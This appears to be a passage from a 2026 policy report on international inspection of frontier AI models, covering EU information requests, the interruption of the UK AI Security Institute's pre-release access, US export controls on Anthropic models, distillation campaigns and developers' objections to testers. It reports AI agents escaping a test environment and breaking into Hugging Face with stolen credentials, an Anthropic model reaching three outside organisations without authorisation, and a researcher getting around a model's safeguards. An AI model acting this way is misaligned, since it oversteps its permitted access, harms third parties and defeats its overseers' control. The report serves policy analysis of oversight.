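According to Mondaq, Article 91 allows the Commission to require information from the developers of general-purpose models, and a poor answer can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might still suggest that companies could ignore them. For some other AI systems, a "simple" request carries no duty to reply.

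The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said they included OpenAI and Anthropic, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The EU can therefore at least question Chinese developers about their unpublished models, which AISI has no legal power to do.

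Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, connects the AI Office's requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office acted after it decided that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

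Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The exclusion for testing may be one difficulty, because both incidents happened during tests. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If her reading is wrong, the Commission would have trouble investigating some of the behaviour that most worries it.

A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and it isn't a test of a model. The Commission has asked developers to describe their own safeguards and evaluations, and it would still have to trust much of what they say. The reports describe no request for access under Article 92, so nobody knows how a developer would react to one or how quickly the AI Office could carry out an evaluation.

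### Joint tests by national institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations similar to AISI, including France and Japan. Several of these organisations use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, which makes it easier to repeat one another's tests. Many of them belong to an international network and have run several joint exercises since 2024.

The institutes' first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had published four months earlier. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in different languages, and its tendency to make up answers that a supplied text did not support. In a later exercise, led by Singapore, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to find out how well the safeguards worked outside English. Another exercise, which used both open-weight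 and closed models, examined AI agents, including their potential to leak sensitive information, commit fraud and carry out cyberattacks.

None of these exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model. Their main purpose was to improve testing methods. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because they word a question differently, allow more attempts or disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. An international body would need to settle these matters before states could rely on its results, so the exercises are useful groundwork. But institutes that test an open-weight model can download it themselves, so they do not face the problem of access.

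In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested unreleased models, including OpenAI's o1, with the developers' cooperation. A larger network would have to persuade developers, and perhaps their governments, to trust every participating institute.

### How the UK's access was interrupted

In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations only, all of them American, according to the company's announcement, quoted in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

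AISI was not among the organisations with access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

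Anthropic's reason for refusing Britain access was less clear. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, says some British officials suspected that the US administration had requested the refusal. The officials were anonymous, their suspicion was unconfirmed, and Anthropic declined to comment.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared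 the models with partners.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Publicly, the British government said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it neither confirmed nor denied the request.

The US official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before release, unless US agencies had already finished with that model. As reported, the policy would delay British testing, not prohibit it. But models are released soon after they are completed, so a delay could leave no time for testing before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had introduced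 on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If AISI had not seen them by then, it had already lost the chance to influence their release.

The companies also had little reason to resist. They could turn AISI away without breaking the law or being fined, whereas defying the White House might have harmed them. If Washington made the same request about the European Commission, the choice would be harder, because the companies could be fined for refusing access under Article 92.

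### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the UK government had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" access to the most powerful models before their release. He also mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and a meeting of AI developers that the King had hosted in Scotland.

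Narayan's speech confirms that AISI had access to some of the newest models. It does not establish that its access had returned to normal, because the only model he named belongs to Google and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, which may be why Narayan spoke of retaining access rather than regaining it. There is still no public confirmation that AISI has tested Mythos 5.1.

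Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. That matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but the interruption may have started earlier. If counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted 40 days, and possibly longer for that model.

When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country that depends on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit. Britain had obtained the reversal through diplomacy and had no enforceable right to the models if Washington changed its position again.

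Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing on 17 November, treat the access as restored but say that AISI can no longer take it for granted. They suggest that AISI put more effort into work that relies less on early access, such as verification research and support for British companies that test AI.

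## Why do states hold back?

In June 2026, three months before the White House interrupted British testing, the US government barred all foreigners from using two American models. The ban is the clearest evidence so far of how a state behaves when it decides that a frontier model is too dangerous to share. It also bears on whether an international body could employ the inspectors it would need.

### The June 2026 directive

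On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any other country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and warned of civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries the report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter. The two products share an underlying model. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a restricted release with some of them lifted.

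Lutnick's letter gave no reason. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then reported the finding to officials. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the administration offered no public account of its own at the time.

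The directive applied only to foreigners, yet Anthropic switched both models off for Americans as well. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. An email address or a payment card doesn't establish someone's nationality. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so Anthropic may never deal with the person who typed the question. The directive also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those Anthropic employed.

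On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and some American organisations regained access to it. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Could foreign inspectors be trusted with a model?

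Governments worry that an international body's staff might pass what they learn to a rival. An inspector may keep ties to a home government, or come under pressure from it after returning. With a frontier model, an inspector could leak a copy of the weights, but could also leak a remembered training method, which a physical search would not detect.

The June letter addressed this risk by applying the same restriction to every foreign national. Under export law, giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". A Kenyan inspector working in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence, and so would a colleague sending the model questions from Geneva. Even black-box testing would have stopped. By its terms, the letter also covered staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's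 launch.

Treating remote use of a model as an export was new, and so was applying export controls to a particular frontier model. Mondaq describes two legal grounds: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a power to require licences where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It isn't clear how far either power extends to cloud access. An international body would be unwise to assume that it would be exempt from such controls under the next administration or in the next emergency.

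The second letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners, so the US government did accept that some foreigners could use Mythos 5 safely. It could exempt an international body's inspectors in the same way. But the government had chosen the organisations those employees worked for, and it could withdraw their exemption. Inspectors would need a standing exemption, agreed before they began work, or a new letter could end a test halfway through.

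Letting the inspected state choose its inspectors can make other governments less likely to trust the results. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that an AI counterpart to the IAEA would need a highly international staff for governments to believe its findings (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*). A team of Americans would reassure the US government but would not persuade China's. A better compromise might be to let the host state vet and reject individual inspectors, while the body keeps the right to send a team of mixed nationality.

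Model details could also leak through attacks on the systems that store them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in US federal systems could attract attackers. An international body that held such details would be the same kind of target, perhaps with weaker defences. It would have less to protect if it took less information away from the developer's premises.

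### A national security asset

Many people in government see a frontier model as closer to an intelligence capability than to a commercial product. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A state that could use such a model before anyone else would have an advantage in attack and defence. Even an accurate test report might reduce that advantage, because a rival that learned which attacks the model could carry out would know what to defend against.

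The US administration holds a version of this view. It set out its policy in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger, and it commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

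The order makes submitting these models for testing voluntary, though reports differ on this. Section 3(b) directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The reports probably differ because of earlier drafts. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes one that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

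"Testing" may also be too strong a word. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The 30 days are also counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release.

A developer could decline to take part without violating the order, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. The June directive, issued ten days later, relied on export law. When the government lifted it, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Such approval is hard to distinguish from the clearance that the order disclaims. Mondaq notes that in June, at the government's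 request, another developer agreed to release its new models to a small group first.

The order neither provides for foreign testers nor rules them out, but they would struggle to check the results because the benchmark is classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. She proposes federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres would be independent of developers, but another government would still have to trust an American institution's findings.

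The best answer to the national security argument is that keeping one's own models secret does not reduce the risk from models built elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese models to match the abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 soon, and notes that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. This gives the United States good reason to want Chinese models checked, but a weaker reason to open its own, unless China would otherwise refuse to admit inspectors. Some specialists would reject even that exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want US-China talks to cover shared technical risks but not access to American models.

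Inspectors could reduce the risk to states by reporting less. A rival can learn much less from a finding that a model has or hasn't crossed an agreed threshold than from a list of the attacks it completed.

### Weaknesses found before they are repaired

A test of a model's cyber abilities can produce a list of unrepaired flaws in software that banks, hospitals and armies use. If foreign inspectors got the list before the repairs were finished, a test meant to reduce risk would give them the means to attack. The White House gave much the same reason for delaying British access in September. Executive Order 14409 follows similar reasoning. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute repairs, and it gives the government access to a model before most other users.

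This is a good argument for delaying inspectors' access, but a poor one for excluding them permanently. Governments could agree to give the host state a fixed period, say 30 days, to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds before inspections begin. The developer would have to hold back the model's release until the inspectors finished; otherwise, they would be examining a product already on sale. Inspectors could also do much of their work on mock networks, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview, to measure a model's ability to attack without attacking real systems.

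Waiting also carries risks. States run much of the same software, so a flaw that the United States keeps secret while it repairs its own systems remains exploitable in Britain and Kenya. The flaw would also not stay secret for long if other models could find it within months.

### Would a global body limit sovereignty?

President Trump has made this objection most forcefully. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he did not want to stifle the growth of a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said the United States could monitor AI on its own through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He disbelieved the warnings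 about AI, which he said came from the same people who had made false predictions about global warming.

The race with China was behind all this. Trump had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

A more careful version of the argument is that Americans can vote out a government that regulates AI badly but not the officials of a global agency. Most of the agency's members would have no frontier developers, so they would bear little of the cost of strict rules, and some would gain if the leading country slowed down. Inspection might begin as fact-finding and turn into a power to decide what American companies may build.

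However, a state can agree to inspection without giving anyone the power to regulate it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and an agency that only reports facts leaves the response to governments. OpenAI has suggested another way to ease the concern, through a body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). The United States might find that easier to accept, but it's hard to see why China would.

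Even without such a body, states are subject to outside control. The June directive cut off users around the world, and their governments had no say in the decision.

Trump's position is also less absolute than his speech suggests. In November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate rules for safety and would work on them together (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). He seems to object more to a worldwide institution than to agreements with a rival.

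### What China has offered

China speaks much more warmly of international cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May, its foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Its spokesperson said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop the technology and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Xi said that no single country should dominate AI.

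China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. A Chinese government-backed research academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Either initiative could help countries learn to test AI, but neither includes an offer to let foreigners inspect an unreleased Chinese model.

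China's dialogue with Washington has been similarly limited. The two governments held talks in September that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive, which are customary terms in Chinese diplomacy. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House later announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

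Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). That would be useful, but neither government would need to see the other's models to do it. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and neither account includes a way to check that the countries do so.

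China has its own reasons for caution, whatever its officials say in public. Inspectors who counted chips would show Washington where its export controls were failing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). If Beijing believes that, it may well see inspections as another way to hold China back.

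In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and was not writing as a government official, but the argument is consistent with what the two governments have achieved so far.

### States with no frontier models to inspect

Most countries have no frontier developer and so no model to withhold, but they can refuse to join a global body, which weakens its claim to be global. They fear that the United States and China will write the rules and everyone else will have to follow them. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

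These countries often want something different from AI governance. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government whose researchers have no access to powerful computers may see little reason to put diplomatic effort into inspecting a laboratory in California. It would also be more exposed than the United States to the chip embargoes that several of the academic proposals use as a penalty.

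Giving these countries votes in the body and jobs on its staff would help. But the models' holders worry more about leaks with each additional nationality given access. The body could ease this conflict by having all members help decide what to test and receive the findings, while only a small, vetted team handles the models. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so at least some countries without frontier developers want the checks to happen. For now, these countries' place in the discussion is insecure, since the UN has authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

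### Would rivals cheat?

States also fear that they would keep an agreement while a rival secretly broke it. Inspections reduce this risk only if they find violations in time and other countries then act. The record of nuclear and chemical inspectors is a reasonable test of both conditions, and Akash Wasil reviews three cases in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024).

By Wasil's account, Iran pursued a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which Iranian whistleblowers exposed, not routine inspections. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, sanctions followed, and the pressure led to a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran reduced its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, arguing among other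 things that the inspections were too weak, and reimposed its own sanctions.

So inspectors missed the start of the programme, but established the facts once they knew where to look. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, notes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions. The United States and Israel disagreed instead about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium much more easily than they can establish a government's intentions.

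**Syria.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It can inspect any member state, in some cases within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021 it found Syria in violation and suspended some of its privileges. The most important obstruction came after the inspectors had done their work, when Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked tougher measures.

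In 2024, the United States concluded that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. But when Wasil wrote in November 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation, and other governments could rely on the American finding but had none from an international body.

These cases give the objection some support. Inspectors can miss a hidden programme, and a powerful state can protect itself or an ally from the consequences. Such protection is an even bigger problem for AI, because the two leading AI powers are both permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any punishment if inspectors caught them cheating. Other states would then have to act outside the Council, for instance by withholding chips or ending their own restraint.

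But the cases don't show that states would be better off without inspectors. If Iran's rivals had relied on their own intelligence services, they would have had the same trouble with enforcement and agreed less about the facts. A state that fears cheating has more reason to want inspectors than one that trusts its rivals, provided it doesn't treat the inspectors' reports as a guarantee.

AI may be easier to inspect than nuclear technology in one respect, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Brundage thinks inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, though the top hundred would be much harder. Inspectors might also fail to notice that a company had switched off one important safety feature.

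Speed is the bigger difference. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to build a weapon once it decided to. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. Inspectors who visited every 90 days would have come at least four times in that year. Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes. Even if a forbidden change took a day, a state could make it just after an inspection and use the result until the next one. To verify rules against such changes, inspectors would need continuous monitoring as well as visits.

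The Iran deal also raises the worry that a partner will abandon an agreement rather than cheat on it. Iran accepted inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and lost much of that relief when a new American president changed policy. A government that opened its AI models to inspectors would face a similar risk, and if its partner withdrew, it could not take back what the inspectors had learned.

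## Why do developers hold back?

Developers also fear that they could not take back what inspectors learn, and they could lose commercial secrets as well as national ones. Their objections vary considerably in strength, partly because each applies more to some kinds of access than to others.

### Which access carries which risk?

Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, to rate how much each kind of access could help someone harm a model or its owner. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps materially, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating. The most relevant ratings follow.

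| What the tester can reach | Access level | Stealing the model | Copying the know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Black- or grey-box | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | Grey- or white-box | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Grey- or white-box | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
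| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | Black- or grey-box | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Grey- or white-box | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Black- or grey-box | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and outside connections | Black- or grey-box | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Grey- or white-box | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

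The full matrix also covers stolen login details, access that stays open after the work ends, and use of the model to cause real-world harm. The first two can make even modest access dangerous, because an intruder who steals a tester's password gets whatever access the tester had.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They rank test results and questions and answers as the least risky, although configuration looks safer than either by their own ratings. They present the ratings as expert judgements open to revision.

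The paper recommends that developers and evaluators agree on what each level of access means. It also recommends common standards for granting, securing, monitoring and ending access, with evaluators requesting only what a test needs. Both groups should collect evidence of actual incidents and revise the ratings accordingly. The paper makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, while developers and evaluators share nearly all the others, such as staff training and contract terms.

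### Theft of the weights

Weight theft is mainly a risk of white-box access, because an inspector who only asks questions has no file to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the origin of the scale now commonly used to discuss it. Each of its five levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
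4. routine operations by leading state hackers
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 mainly to stop non-state attackers, a goal well short of level 5. An international body that kept copies of several companies' models would need level 4 or 5. Each extra copy also adds risk. If every holder had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders would lose its copy that year would be nearly 10 per cent.

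Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risks they describe with real incidents, of which the leak of Meta's LLaMA most resembles an inspection. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without properly restricting access, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against sending copies to inspectors, but a much weaker one against letting them work on the developer's own machines, with logged sessions and no way to take files out. None of the paper's examples involves an evaluator stealing a closed model, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies disclose few incidents.

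### Loss of trade secrets

A competitor that learns how a developer trained its model could save a lot of time and money without seeing the weights. This risk grows with grey-box access and is greatest when inspectors see the training data. Even black-box access isn't entirely safe, since researchers have extracted part of a commercial model through its public interface.

In the best-known case, US prosecutors in 2025 charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The case shows that such secrets are worth stealing, but because it involves an insider, it does not show that evaluators are likely to steal them.

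Developers could reduce the risk by sharing only the information needed to check a particular claim. An inspector checking a limit on training, for example, probably doesn't need to know how the developer put together its training data. Hurel and colleagues also suggest dividing information into compartments and using non-compete clauses, which would make it harder for an evaluator to take one developer's methods to another.

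### Distillation

Distillation is developers' best-documented worry, and it applies even to black-box access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

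Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, so the developers could train on the reasoning as well as the answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

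The alleged campaigns later grew much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi chatbot's own. Because these requests came from real people, they would be harder to recognise as distillation than a flood of similar prompts.

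Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of the cases it describes, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Infobae reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but switched to an older model because Fable's defences were harder to break. If so, a developer's own safeguards can make distillation more difficult.

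Other American sources make similar claims. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February memo to a congressional committee, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024.

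China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called a similar White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's attributions rest largely on account and network data that outsiders cannot check, and its figures are hard to reconcile. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic mentioned just over 3,500 accounts. The periods differ, and the smaller number may cover only the accounts in use at the peak.

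It is also unclear how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges does not measure this. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it uses the distillation campaigns to argue for tighter chip export controls. It calls distillation widely used and legitimate when developers apply it to their own models, so its complaint is about the lack of permission.

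The joint exercise that Singapore led used just over 6,000 prompts. Alibaba's alleged total was about 25,000 times larger, so a short black-box test by inspectors poses little risk by comparison. But DeepSeek's total in February was only about 25 times larger than the exercise's, and an inspector with grey-box access might see the model's full reasoning, which the distillers worked hard to extract. Developers therefore have good reason to control long grey-box tests.

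However, refusing inspectors would not have stopped these campaigns, because they came through commercial accounts. An agreement could limit any added risk by capping the number of questions, forbidding the use of answers for training and requiring inspectors to delete their transcripts. Hurel and colleagues also suggest that developers review the pattern of queries, but this could reveal the secret test questions to the developer. A neutral party could keep the logs instead and open them only if it suspected misuse.

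### Delay and repeated tests

Any level of access can delay a release, and deeper tests usually take longer. If a new generation of models arrives every one to two years, as Belfield assumes, a 30-day wait takes up 4 to 8 per cent of the time before the next one. The delay matters more when a rival is close behind. The UK institute estimates that recent Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, so 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

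A common waiting period would at least stop participating developers from gaining on one another, though all of them would lose ground to developers outside the agreement. Testers could also start earlier, on an unfinished version of the model, which is how pre-release evaluation typically works, according to Hurel and colleagues. But someone would then have to check that later changes had not affected the results.

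Repeated testing makes the delay worse. Britain and ten other countries have national institutes of this kind. If each took a week to test a new model, one after another, testing would take eleven weeks. They could all test at once, but the developer would then have to vet eleven teams and protect eleven sets of passwords.

Developers therefore have a selfish reason to support an international body, which could test a model once on behalf of all its members. A single test would save developers time only if the members accepted the result and gave up their own tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend the more modest step of making national frameworks compatible, so that evaluators who work across borders do not face contradictory requirements.

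### Legal liability for what testers find

An unfavourable test can also create legal trouble, whatever the level of access. The EU can fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act. A developer that released a model after receiving a report of a dangerous ability would struggle to claim that it could not have known. People harmed by the model might also use the report in court. This concern follows from how negligence law works, and it's hard to tell how often it has led a company to refuse testers.

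Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. They also suggest liability waivers for good-faith research, but those would mainly protect the evaluator. A blanket waiver for developers would be a mistake, because it would remove one of their reasons to fix the problems. A better rule might protect a developer for a limited time while it repairs a fault, and end that protection if it releases the model unrepaired.

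### Tests that cause harm

Testers have to let a model try to attack a computer network to find out whether it can. The danger comes mostly from giving the model tools and an outside connection and removing its safeguards, so it can arise even when testers have much less than white-box access.

The Hugging Face break-in shows what can go wrong. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from testing and used stolen credentials to get in, looking for information they needed for a task.

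OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the incident is no reason to think that outside testers would be more careless than developers. It does suggest that both need a properly isolated network and someone with the authority to stop a test. Before an international inspection, the parties should also agree on who would pay for damage to others.

### What have developers already accepted?

Leading developers have given outsiders access despite these objections. Several let the UK's institute test their models before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine its internal records. This went beyond testing a model, although the two organisations described their investigation as brief.

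On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside it. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in widening evaluators' access, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Embedding addresses much of the concern about weight theft, because evaluators work where the model already is. But it exposes more trade secrets, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

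On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Neither the accord nor the September pledges give an international body a right to inspect anything, but they make it harder for the companies to argue that no outsider can safely work near a frontier model.

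### The dismissals at OpenAI

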